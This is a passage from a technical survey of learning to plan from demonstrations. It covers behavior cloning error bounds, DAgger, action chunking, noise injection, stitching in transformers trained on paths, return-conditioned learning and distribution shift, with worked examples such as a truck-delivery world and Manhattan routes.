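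The recordings in both papers came from random actions or systematic exploration, which tend to show many different situations. But random runs can be a poor source if they get stuck. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a box in a corner can never come out, so Jansen and colleagues also used a version in which the player can pull boxes. A demonstrator who always takes the shortest solution would avoid such traps, but many more wrong models would probably fit the recordings.

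## Copying the demonstrator's actions without a model

An action model describes what actions do, and a planning program uses it to choose among them. *Behavior cloning* instead trains a policy, without an action model, to predict the action the demonstrator took in each recorded state. A policy that serves more than one goal needs the goal as part of its input. For example, with the package on board at B, the right action is to unload if the package belongs at B and to drive on if it belongs at C.

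Let Π be the set of policies the learner can choose from, for example all possible settings of a neural network. As Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe it, the simplest form of behavior cloning picks the policy π in Π with the lowest training error. This is the share of recorded steps at which π would not have taken the demonstrator's action:

(1/(mL)) · Σ (over m runs) Σ (over L steps) 1[π(s) ≠ a].

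The training error covers only states that the demonstrator visited, because the recordings contain no right answers for any others. But a mistake can lead to a state no demonstrator ever reached. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, imagine a robot that has to wash a cup and closes its gripper without securing it. If the demonstrators always got hold of the cup, no recording shows what to do with an empty gripper, and the copy may go on to wash nothing. An ordinary policy can't refuse either, since it returns some action in every state. (A later section covers learners that may stop, such as the one in *Learning When to Stop* (2026).)

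### From single steps to whole runs

If the copy would, on average, choose a different action from the demonstrator at a fraction ε of the steps in the demonstrator's runs, how often will it reach the goal?

Imagine that the demonstrator solves a new problem while the copy only watches and names the action it would take at each step. Assume that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state. The probability of at least one disagreement is at most the sum of the probabilities for the L steps, which is Lε. In all other runs, the copy would have produced the same run if it had been in control, given the same luck with random outcomes. Therefore

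Pr[the copy follows the demonstrator for all L steps] ≥ 1 − Lε.

The demonstrator reaches the goal with probability p, and the copy departs from the demonstrator's run with probability at most Lε, so

Pr[the copy reaches the goal] ≥ p − Lε.

With ε = 1 percent and L = 100, the bound is p − 1, which guarantees nothing. If mistakes were independent, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, of runs would contain none. The bound is lower because the same average error is compatible with very different results:

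| How the mistakes are spread | Wrong steps | Runs without a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in every run | 1% | 0% |
| Independent of one another | 1% | 37% |
| All in the same 1% of runs | 1% | 99% |

The top row is plausible. If a delivery takes 100 steps and the copy gets every step right except the unloading, it predicts 99 percent of actions correctly but never delivers a package.

The bound counts every departure from the demonstrator's run as a failure, although a copy that takes a detour may still arrive.

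Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published an influential analysis of this problem in 2010. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, restate its main result. Each step earns a payoff of up to 1, and after its first mistake the copy may earn nothing more. A first mistake at step t then costs up to L − t + 1, and the expected loss is at most

Lε + (L−1)ε(1−ε) + … + ε(1−ε)^(L−1) ≤ L²ε.

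With ε = 0.1 percent, the sum on the left is 4.9 for 100 steps and 18.8 for 200, so doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the loss. This is the quadratic growth in loss usually associated with behavior cloning. A planner that only has to reach a goal gets its reward once, at the end, so the loss in the bound grows in proportion to L instead of L².

### Asking about the copy's own mistakes

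In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to collect the demonstrator's missing answers. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the procedure, the copy acts, the demonstrator names the correct action for each state the copy reached, and the learner adds these answers to its data and retrains. After several rounds, the training data include the states that the copy's mistakes lead to. In the washing example, the demonstrator would see the empty gripper and answer "try again".

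The benefit depends on whether mistakes can be put right. Foster and colleagues express this with a *recoverability* parameter μ, the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over right afterwards. Up to constants, DAgger's loss is at most

μ · L · ln|Π| / m,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and m the number of runs. The classical bound for behavior cloning has the full range of payoffs in place of μ. For a goal that is either reached or not, this range is 1. If no single wrong action lowers the demonstrator's chance of success by more than two percentage points, μ is 0.02 and DAgger's bound is 50 times lower. If the robot can drop the cup and break it, μ may be close to 1, and the advantage disappears.

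DAgger also needs a demonstrator who is available during training and can say what to do in situations they would never have got into.

### How much of the cost is unavoidable

Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic cost assumed a policy that errs at a given rate and did not show whether a better learner could avoid such errors. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning solves that example perfectly after a single demonstration, so they constructed a world that is hard for every learner.

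The environment has one common state, many rare ones and a dead end. In each ordinary state, the demonstrator's action leads to a fresh random draw from the ordinary states, and any other action leads permanently to the dead end. With m recorded runs, each rare state has probability 1/(m+1) at each step. The chance that none of the recordings shows a particular rare state at a particular step is about 37 percent. If the learner meets a state that the recordings don't show at that step, it can only guess the demonstrator's action. Having seen the state at another step doesn't help, because the demonstrator's rule may change from step to step.

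With |S| states, every learner loses at least on the order of |S|L²/m in the worst case. Asking the demonstrator doesn't help in this world, because a learner that tries its own action ends up in the dead end, where there is nothing left to ask about. The learner therefore does best to follow the demonstrator, which yields the same data as ordinary recordings.

Behavior cloning achieves this rate, so it is optimal in the worst case up to a constant factor. Rajaraman and colleagues show that its average error per step is at most 4|S|/(9m), because it errs only in states missing from the recordings. In the truck example, each combination of a state and a delivery goal counts as a state, so |S| = 36. Deliveries take at most four steps, so the average failure rate is at most 64/m, or 5 percent with 1,280 demonstrations.

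With ten locations instead of three, there are 1,100 combinations, and the requirement rises to about 39,000. The bound for safe action models with general descriptions stays at 324, since the rules for driving and loading are the same for every goal. A copy that treats each combination separately needs examples of what the demonstrator does for each goal. It also can't join pieces of different recordings as a planner does, although neural networks described in a later section sometimes can.

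Knowing the effects of actions helps even a learner that copies the demonstrator. Rajaraman and colleagues give such a learner the exact probabilities of all outcomes. It copies the demonstrator in every state that appears in one half of the recordings. In the remaining states, it chooses actions so that the resulting runs resemble those in the other half. This reduces the order of the loss from |S|L²/m to |S|L^(3/2)/m, a factor of ten for 100 steps. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved that no learner can improve on the power 3/2 in general, even with this knowledge.

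### Counting runs instead of steps

The factor L in p − Lε comes from measuring errors one step at a time. Based on the table of mistakes above, one could instead measure the share of runs that contain any disagreement.

For policies without randomness, this needs only the kind of counting argument that Stern and Juba used for action models. Suppose Π contains the demonstrator's own policy, and the learner picks any policy that agrees with every recorded step. Call a policy bad if it would depart from the demonstrator in more than a share ε of runs. A bad policy agrees with m independent runs with probability below (1−ε)^m. With probability at least 1−δ, no bad policy is left after

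m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln|Π| + ln(1/δ))

runs, and the copy then succeeds with probability at least p−ε. The horizon has disappeared. In the truck example there are 36 combinations of state and goal and 12 possible answers for each, so |Π| is 12³⁶. For ε = δ = 5 percent, about 1,850 demonstrations are enough.

The copy's mistakes can lead it to unfamiliar states, but what it does there doesn't affect the bound, which already counts any run with a disagreement as a failure. The copy's run and the demonstrator's run are identical until the first disagreement, so the probability that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is in control. Foster and colleagues call this symmetry perhaps the most critical step of their proof.

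Their theorem covers the *logarithmic loss*, the standard way to train a network that assigns a probability to each possible action. For every recorded step, the loss adds ln(1/π(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action. The sum over a run depends on the product of these probabilities, so the loss measures how well the policy predicts the demonstrator's choices over the whole run. If the demonstrator doesn't randomize, the loss in success rate is at most

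8 · ln(2|Π|/δ) / m

with probability at least 1−δ. For payoffs at every step, the bound is multiplied by their largest possible total, so it grows with L rather than L².

This improvement depends on several conditions:

- **One policy for all steps.** If the learner has a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| grows in proportion to L and the horizon returns. This is why the theorem doesn't contradict the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, whose demonstrator may change the rule at every step.
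- **A candidate that matches the demonstrator.** If even the best policy in Π errs in 0.1 percent of steps, ordinary behavior cloning can still lose ten percentage points over 100 steps, however many demonstrations it has.
- **A demonstrator who doesn't randomize.** Otherwise the number of demonstrations may have to grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

Foster and colleagues tested the theorem with neural networks that copied other networks of the same design, so a matching candidate existed. With payoffs scaled to the same total, longer runs didn't noticeably increase the loss for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game BeamRider. The loss did grow with length when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Longer sequences needed a more complex policy, which the theorem accounts for through |Π|.

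Asking the demonstrator questions can still save a lot of data when the demonstrator's behavior is hard to predict but easy to correct. Suppose a driver picks the first stop of each trip by some intricate random pattern and can reach the customer easily from any stop. A learner that has only recordings must reproduce the pattern, while DAgger can pick any first stop and ask the driver how to continue from there. Foster and colleagues prove that the difference in how much data the two need can be arbitrarily large in a task with just two steps.

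Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, found another way to avoid the 1/ε² requirement when the demonstrator is imperfect. Their learner may return more than one complete answer to each problem, and each answer could be a whole plan. Suppose only one of two plans works, and the demonstrator picks it 52 percent of the time. To come within one percentage point of that success rate, a learner that may return only one plan must learn which plan the demonstrator picks more often, which takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. A learner that may return both plans doesn't need this information, because one of the two is sure to work.

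In general, allowing two or more answers reduces the requirement from the order of 1/ε² to 1/ε. The proof assumes that the true scoring rule is on a known, finite list. It also counts only the best answer, so in practice someone must be able to tell which plan works before carrying it out.

### When actions are continuous

All of these bounds count how often the copy takes exactly the same action as the demonstrator. For a steering angle or a motor force, that may never happen. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can get ever closer to the right value and still count as wrong every time. Performance then depends on whether small deviations stay small.

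They prove that small deviations can grow exponentially even in worlds that look harmless. In their construction, the effect of any push fades exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. The core is a pair of worlds with two coordinates, x and y, and two control inputs, u and v. With one choice of their parameter, the next values are:

| | Next x | Next y |
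| --- | --- | --- |
| World 1 | 1.5x + 0.75y + u | −0.75x + v |
| World 2 | −0.875x + 0.75y + u | v |

The demonstrator knows which world it is in and chooses u and v so that both coordinates become zero in one step. Half of the recordings start with x = 0. In these, the demonstrator uses u = −0.75y in both worlds, and the recordings look the same in both. The other half start in a separate region, where a complicated formula gives the push that leads exactly to zero. Every recording shows the system at rest from the second state on, so longer recordings add no information.

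The copy learns the formula only approximately, so it lands slightly away from x = 0, in a state that no recording covers. Near zero, a smooth policy behaves almost like u = ax − 0.75y for some number a. The recordings determine the 0.75 but not a. Each step then multiplies x by 1.5 + a in World 1 and by −0.875 + a in World 2. The deviation shrinks in World 1 only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in World 2 only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value of a works in both.

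The best compromise makes the deviation grow by 19 percent per step in either world. At that rate, a deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 after about 40 steps. More demonstrations reduce the initial deviation, but if doubling their number halves it, the deviation takes only about four more steps to exceed 1.

Without control, both worlds would return to rest. In World 1, the influence of y brings x back, and the copied term −0.75y cancels this influence. Accurately copying the demonstrator's actions therefore destabilizes World 1.

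The full theorem guarantees that, in some world in the family, the deviation grows by at least 5 percent per step, up to a fixed ceiling. It applies to every learner that has only demonstrations and doesn't know the dynamics, if its policy is smooth and depends only on the current state, and any noise the policy adds doesn't depend on the state. For systems that are unstable when left alone, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the deviation can double at every step, whatever kind of policy the learner uses.

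In simulations of the stable construction, the learned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training, but its error when it was actually run rose. Purely random actions did better than any learned policy. Low training error therefore did not show that a learned policy would work.

### Several actions at a time

Many robot policies now predict a short sequence of actions and carry out several of them before observing the state again, a practice known as *action chunking*. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that chunking can stop the error from growing exponentially if the system is stable when left alone. Between observations, the copy can't react wrongly to its own deviation, and the system's stability makes the deviation fade. If the chunks are long enough,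 the error over a whole run is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrator's states, however long the run is. The proof also assumes that the copy's actions would be stable under the dynamics that the copy implicitly predicts.

When a simulated robot arm had to hang up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks of predicted actions greatly increased the success rate. Predicting long sequences was not enough if the robot carried out only the first action each time. The system was stable because the policy gave target positions and a fast low-level controller moved the arm to them. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

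*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) casts doubt on a common explanation for chunking, also mentioned in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, that fewer decisions leave fewer opportunities for errors to build up. In smooth systems without randomness, errors can grow by a factor on the order of 2^L, and chunks of k actions reduce this to about (k+1)^(L/k). With L = 100 and k = 10, the factor falls from about 10³⁰ to 26 billion. But a policy that decides at every step, using the state from some steps earlier, achieves the same reduction, so the benefit in this setting comes from acting on older information rather than from deciding less often. A factor of 26 billion is still too large to be a useful guarantee, which shows how much the result of Zhang and colleagues depends on the assumption of stability.

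That assumption may often fail. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) measured how errors spread from individual states, both when the policy carried out its chunk and when it replanned. Few states were clearly stable, and where the measurement gave a clear result, errors often grew. The study concludes that ordinary imitation doesn't reliably teach policies to recover from errors, and recommends training them on disturbed situations.

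### Disturbing the demonstrator on purpose

Demonstrations can include off-course situations from the start. In the method that Zhang and colleagues analyze, the demonstrator chooses an action, and the system adds random noise before carrying it out but records the intended action. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, and the following steps show how the demonstrator gets back.

The noise doesn't have to cover every possible state. It enters through the actions, as the copy's own mistakes do, so it pushes the system mostly in the directions in which those mistakes would grow fastest. Zhang and colleagues assume that the system and the policies are smooth and that the demonstrator can recover from small disturbances. If half of the runs are noisy, the squared error over a run is then at most on the order of

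L · (training error) / σ²,

where σ is the strength of the noise and the training error is the total squared error over a run. The bound grows only in proportion to the horizon, even for systems that are unstable when left alone. This doesn't contradict Simchowitz and colleagues, whose theorem concerns undisturbed demonstrations. They also prove that exponential growth disappears if the demonstrator's own runs are spread widely enough.

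The other half of the runs must be free of noise because, in a nonlinear system, noise can shift the average course. A copy trained only on noisy runs would learn too little about the course it should follow. Adding clean runs removes this error, so σ can be fairly large.

In HalfCheetah, one round of noisy recordings worked about as well as DAgger, which needs the demonstrator again after every round. With strong noise, copying the demonstrator's intended actions improved performance, but copying the actions as carried out, noise included, severely hurt it. Zhang and colleagues caution that adding noise may be undesirable for robots that do very delicate work.

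The noisy runs are worse solutions than the demonstrator's normal ones, and some may miss the goal. The problems can stay the same, but the runs no longer come from the distribution that the demonstrator would produce on new problems. This deliberate mismatch helps a learner that copies the demonstrator's actions, because its own runs will not follow that distribution exactly either.

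## Neural networks trained on paths and the choice of paths

A neural network can learn to plan by completing recorded paths. Each training example lists a start and a goal, then the steps of one path between them, and the network learns to predict each step from what comes before it. After training, it receives only a new start and goal and produces the steps one at a time. This is behavior cloning with the goal as part of the input, so the bounds in the previous section apply under the same conditions. But such a network has no safety proof. It can produce an impossible step at any point, and only experiments can show how often it does. Most of the networks below are small and were trained only on paths, so their success rates don't carry over to large general-purpose models.

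Many of these experiments concern *stitching*, which means reaching goal C from A when the recordings contain a path from A to B and one from B to C, but none from A to C. The truck planner did this when it joined pieces of two recordings. Any planner with an action model can stitch, because it searches over single steps and can combine steps from different runs. Training a network to predict the next step doesn't guarantee that it can stitch.

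### A goal two recordings away

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, analyzed the problem for graphs, whose nodes stand for states and whose one-way edges stand for actions. They trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on paths written as lists of nodes. In a simplified transformer, the score of each candidate k for the next node is the sum of two learned numbers:

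score(k) = M(current node, k) + V(goal, k).

M(i, k) becomes large if some recorded path contains a step from i to k. V(g, k) becomes large if k occurs after the start on some recorded path to g. If V were large for every node that can reach the goal, the highest-scoring node would always be a neighbor from which the goal is reachable. Even a one-layer transformer can store all these numbers if it is wide enough, so the architecture doesn't prevent this.

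The obstacle is what the recordings teach. Suppose roads lead from A to B, from A to D and from B to C, and the recordings contain each road only as a separate trip. The network now has to get from A to C:

| Candidate | Recorded step from A (M) | On a recorded path to C (V) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | yes | no |
| D | yes | no |
| C | no | yes |

B is the right choice, but its score doesn't distinguish it from D, a dead end. The network may even output C immediately, although no road leads from A to C.

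More training on the same recordings doesn't help. Each update changes V(g, k) in proportion to

(times k came next on recorded paths to g) − (times the network predicted k there).

B is never on the way to C in the recorded paths, so the first number is zero, while the second is positive. Every update therefore lowers V(C, B), just as it lowers V(C, D), because the training objective rewards matching the recorded frequencies.

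Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, measured the effect in random graphs with 100 nodes. The training data contained every single edge, plus sample paths for 10 percent of the connected pairs of nodes. They sorted the test pairs by how many steps the network must take from the start before it joins a recorded path to the goal. (In the example with A and C, it takes two.) They also trained networks to predict two or three steps ahead:

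| Steps to a recorded path | Next-step training | Best variant that predicts further ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 92.6% | 96.4% |
| 1 | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| 2 | 63.8% | 72.8% |
| 3 or more | 30.8% | 45.4% |

Next-step training scored 89 percent averaged over all test paths. Pairs that need stitching were rare, so the average mostly hides the poor results on them.

Predicting two steps ahead helps because training also raises the values of nodes that are on no recorded path to the goal. Suppose a recording goes from E through F to C, and the network has learned from other recordings that B also leads directly to C. At E, the network must predict that C comes two steps later. Any node with a known step to C supports that prediction, so training raises V(C, B) along with V(C, F). It also raises M(E, B), although there is no road from E to B. Zhong and colleagues found this side effect to be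 small.

The gain depends on the size of the neural network. In graphs with 300 nodes, simple two-step training did worse than next-step training on pairs two steps from a recorded path (50 against 56 percent) until the researchers widened the network. In Blocksworld, a standard planning domain about stacking blocks, their best variant raised accuracy from 78 to 86 percent with the largest training set.

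*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes another way next-step training can fail. In a star graph, several arms leave a central node, and only the first step requires a choice. During training, the network receives the correct earlier nodes as input, so it can predict almost every step by following the only edge out of the last node, without learning to choose the right arm. Networks that had to predict several steps at once did better on this task as the training data grew.

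### Runs that never leave their part of the maze

The same gap appears when demonstrators have different habits. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, studied a common training method that takes any state and action from a run and treats a later state of the same run as the goal. If one driver only travels between A and B and another only between B and C, no run contains both A and C, so the method never trains on reaching C from A, even with infinitely many recordings.

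To test this, Ghugare and colleagues let several policies collect runs in simulated mazes, each within its own region, and then tested methods trained on those runs on routes between regions. Two well-known methods, RvS and Decision Transformer, did poorly. Neither ten times as much data nor a deeper network improved Decision Transformer's results much. Both methods had done well in earlier tests with the same mazes, but the researchers found that most of the start and goal pairs in those tests already occurred together in the training data.

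Their remedy changes the goals in the training data. If an example records a step from A toward goal B, the program finds another run that passes close to B and picks a later state in that run, C, as the new goal. The network then learns to take the same step from A when the goal is C. This improved RvS on five of six maze tasks, and across all experiments it raised success by a factor of up to 2.5. However, the program needs a reliable measure of closeness, because two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close together without any path between them.

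*Temporal-difference learning* can stitch without such changes to the data. It estimates a state's value, meaning how easily the state leads to a goal, from the value of the next state. Once B has a high value for goal C, the recorded step from A to B gives A a high value too. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) instead adds to supervised training an estimate of the probability of reaching the goal, and chooses actions that maximize this estimate.

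OGBench, a collection of simulated tasks from 2025, is now a standard test for learning to reach goals from fixed recordings. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) describes several kinds of data for its maze tasks. In the "navigate" runs, the agent heads for randomly chosen goals. In the "explore" runs, it moves in random directions with a lot of noise. The "stitch" runs are short, so a learner must combine them to reach distant goals. The usual test has five tasks per maze, with 50 attempts at each.

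Distant goals remain hard to reach, and success varies widely between goals in the same maze. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares 13 methods on standard OGBench tasks, which test long-distance planning in general and not only stitching. In a large maze with a point-shaped agent, one temporal-difference method, implicit V-learning, succeeded in 94 and 100 percent of attempts on two tasks but in 0 and 3 percent on two others. On one task in the large maze for a simulated humanoid, the best method reached the goal in 9 percent of attempts.

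### Asking for a result

Instead of a goal state, the input can be a result, such as a high score or an on-time delivery. The network learns which actions the demonstrator took in runs that ended with each result, and the user then asks for a good one. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what policy this produces with unlimited data:

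π(a | s, result) = β(a | s) · P(result | s, a) / P(result | s).

Here β(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and the other two terms are the probabilities of the result in the demonstrator's runs. The policy therefore depends on both how well an action works and how often the demonstrator used it.

For example, a truck can reach C by a main road, which always works, or over a mountain pass, where half of all trips get stuck in snow. A demonstrator who takes each route half the time arrives in 75 percent of runs. A third of the successful runs went over the pass, so a network trained on these runs and given arrival as its goal will take the pass a third of the time and arrive in 83 percent of runs. If the demonstrator takes the pass 99 percent of the time, the network takes it 98 percent of the time and arrives in 51 percent of runs. More recordings of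 the same kind don't change these numbers. A planner that compared the two routes' success rates would always take the road.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved when the method works. Suppose each step earns a payoff between 0 and 1, and the requested result is a total score. The proof has three conditions:

- **The result occurs in the data.** From every start state, the demonstrator's runs achieve exactly the requested score with probability at least α.
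- **Outcomes are nearly certain.** Each action has its usual outcome except with probability at most ν.
- **The request stays consistent.** After each step, the user subtracts the payoff already earned from the requested score.

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the average score then falls short of the requested one by at most

ν · (1/α + 2) · H²,

where H is the horizon. If outcomes are certain, ν is zero, and the network achieves the best possible score whenever the user asks for it and it occurs in the data. With H = 10, ν = 0.1 percent and α = 10 percent, the loss is at most 1.2 points out of 10. If the requested score occurs in only 1 percent of runs, the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing.

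Even when outcomes are deterministic, the network can need an enormous amount of data. In one of their examples, the only rewarding action after the right first move is worth one point, and the demonstrator takes it one time in ten. After the wrong first move, the rewarding action is worth half a point, but the demonstrator takes it half the time. Low totals are therefore more common after the wrong move, and the network prefers the right one only for totals above H/2, where H is the horizon. A run reaches such a total with probability at most 10^(−H/2), so a horizon of 20 would require about ten billion runs. A method that combines single steps needs only enough data to cover each step.

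*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a gambling example in which a demonstrator chooses at random among three actions. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time, but its average payoff is −2.5. The third also loses money on average. A network conditioned on a payoff of 1 chooses the second action a third of the time, because that action produced a third of the runs that paid 1. The network's average payoff is therefore −0.17, although it could have received 1 every time by choosing the first action. The losing runs are still in the data, but they have a different label, so the effect resembles deleting failed runs.

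"You Can't Count on Luck" proved that a network trained to imitate the actions that led to a given result can reliably deliver that result only if knowing the result reveals nothing about how chance events in the run turned out. Its method, ESPER, therefore sorts runs into groups that reflect the demonstrator's behavior but not luck, and labels each run with its group's average payoff. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER scored 0.99 in Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, compared with 0.80 for ordinary training on results. In the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 and ordinary training 0.57.

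Goals can cause the same problem as scores. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses it in OGBench, where one maze contains black holes that transport the agent unpredictably.

### Shortest routes and random walks through Manhattan

On a street map, each turn always leads to the same place, which makes the effect of the demonstrator's routes easier to see. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each example gave the origin, the destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". One training set contained shortest paths, another contained shortest paths on maps with randomly perturbed street lengths, and the third contained random walks. No pair of origin and destination appeared in both training and testing.

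All three networks found valid routes for 96 to 99 percent of new pairs. In 97 percent of cases, the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest one. Vafa and colleagues then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn that it considered least likely, while making sure that a route to the destination remained. The table shows the share of valid routes:

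| Training routes | Number of routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Perturbed shortest paths | 31 million | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

A shortest path in these data has about 38 turns on average, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly two thirds of routes contain no detour. The network completed about the same share of routes, which suggests that it almost never recovered from even one wrong turn.

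The random-walk network also had the most data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of path. But the amount of data alone can't explain the results. The network trained on perturbed shortest paths had more than ten times as many paths as the one trained on exact shortest paths and was 17 times larger, yet it handled detours no better. Perturbed shortest paths apparently still include too few of the situations that follow a bad turn.

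Vafa and colleagues saw the same pattern in the board game Othello. When they forced moves on the networks, one trained on artificially generated games still produced nearly perfect games, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

They also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by each network's routes. Even the random-walk network's map contained impossible streets, and they concluded that none of the networks had recovered the true map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, came to a different conclusion by examining the inside of the same networks:

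| Training routes | Intersections reliably identifiable | Streets recovered | Success with 75% detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Perturbed shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The middle columns show what the researchers could read from the network's internal activity. The random-walk network contains an accurate map but sometimes fails to track the taxi's position on it. When the researchers edited this internal position, the network usually chose the next turn as if the taxi were at the new place, so it uses the map to navigate.

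The model mostly loses track of its position in situations that were rare in training. Training rides typically started nine moves from their destination, while half of the test pairs were at least 32 moves apart. States at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 moves from the destination made up 0.1 percent of the training data but 5.4 percent of one test. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal for the correct position, success with detours rose from 63 to 72 percent. So random walks lack variety in some respects, and training on longer trips might help further.

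They consider the data the most important of the factors they compared. A smaller network trained on random walks succeeded in 77.5 percent of detour tests. Adding the training objective from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which trains the network to predict its own next internal state, made the internal street map more accurate but raised the success rate only to 78.5 percent.

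A network trained on random walks also learns to wander. On the distant pairs, it reached the destination within 99 moves only 81 percent of the time. But Beckmann and colleagues found a single internal direction that controls this wandering. Adjusting it could shift the network toward nearly shortest routes, so the network already contained the information needed for efficient routes.

### Scripted and noisy demonstrations of one task

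The Manhattan training sets differ in size, but two OGBench data sets can be compared at equal size. Each contains one million steps of a simulated robot arm moving a cube. In the "play" data, the arm follows fixed scripts that nearly always succeed, with some noise in the actions. These runs cover few situations and never show the arm correcting an error. In the "noisy" data, a policy reacts to the current state, but strong random noise disturbs its actions. These runs are much clumsier but cover many more situations.

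Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2025), in *Planning as Descent*, trained a planner on each data set. Their network doesn't predict one step at a time. It learns to score whole future trajectories, with low scores for those that look physically plausible and reach the goal. To plan, the system starts from 768 random trajectories, adjusts each to lower its score, and picks one of the best five. It normally carries out a single action and then plans again. They report these success rates, with the figures for earlier methods taken from the OGBench benchmark:

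| Method | Play data | Noisy data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning as Descent | 95% | 98% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 68% | 99% |
| Implicit V-learning | 53% | 71% |
| Behavior cloning | 6% | 8% |

The success rates of three other methods rose from between 5 and 19 percent to between 25 and 41 percent. For Planning as Descent, the difference is only three percentage points, because frequent replanning largely made up for the narrow play data. When it carried out four actions before planning again, its success rate fell to 64 percent with the play data but only to 90 percent with the noisy data. With 16 actions, the version trained on play data succeeded 10 percent of the time.

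Successful runs were also shorter with the noisy data, averaging 63 steps instead of 78. Vélez García and colleagues suggest that the planner could combine pieces of clumsy runs into better plans, while the scripted runs limited it to following the script. However, they tested only one simulated task with a single cube. The noisy demonstrator also reacted to its own errors, which the scripted one didn't, so the recorded corrections may have helped as much as the wider range of situations.

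Taken with the Manhattan results, this suggests that expert demonstrations are the more efficient choice when new problems resemble the recorded ones and nothing pushes a run off course. About 3 million shortest paths were enough for a network to find the shortest route for almost every new pair. The network trained on random walks used about 30 times as many routes, and the routes it produced were longer. Varied data is worth the extra data required when detours are likely, when the planner can't observe and replan often, or when no single recording is enough to reach the goal.

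How much variety helps also depends on the learner. A cautious action-model learner can learn from new situations even when the run that reaches them is pointless. Methods that estimate which steps lead toward a goal can pick useful steps out of bad runs. Behavior cloning has no such filter, which is probably why the noisy cube data hardly helped it. The noise injection described in the previous section suits behavior cloning better, because the recorded actions are still the ones the expert intended. Stitching requires varied runs that overlap. Many different routes around A don't help it reach C if none of them meets a run that continues to C.

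## How much change between demonstrations and deployment a guarantee can absorb

A guarantee holds for the conditions under which someone recorded the demonstrations. These conditions can change in several ways, and each change removes a different part of the guarantee:

| Change | In the truck world | What the guarantee loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other problems | More packages start at C than before | The limit ε on refusals and failures |
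| Another demonstrator | A novice made the recordings, but the planner should match an expert | The comparison with the demonstrator's success rate p |
| States that only the learner reaches | The learned policy drives where no recorded run went | Error rates measured on recorded steps |
| Other rules | A bridge closes to loaded trucks | Safety, and the limits on failures too |

In a deterministic world, a safe action model's plans fail only if the rules change. The other changes in the table can only make the planner refuse to give a plan more often. A rule change is harmless if it only removes preconditions from an action, because plans that meet all the old preconditions still work. Plans fail when an action gains a precondition that the model lacks, or when its effects change.

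### Other problems

Let B be the set of problems that the planner fails to solve, including solvable ones that it refuses. Problems came from a distribution P when the demonstrations were made, and P(B) is at most ε. In use, they come from another distribution Q. If no problem is more than C times as likely under Q as under P, then

Q(B) = Σ Q(x) ≤ C · Σ P(x) = C · P(B) ≤ Cε,

where both sums run over the problems x in B. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use a general version of this inequality, which holds for any error that cannot be negative.

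With C = 4, a failure rate of 5 percent can rise to 20 percent. To keep it at 5 percent after the change, the planner needs an ε of 1.25 percent beforehand. Juba and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to 1/ε, so the truck example then requires 1,295 trajectories instead of 324.

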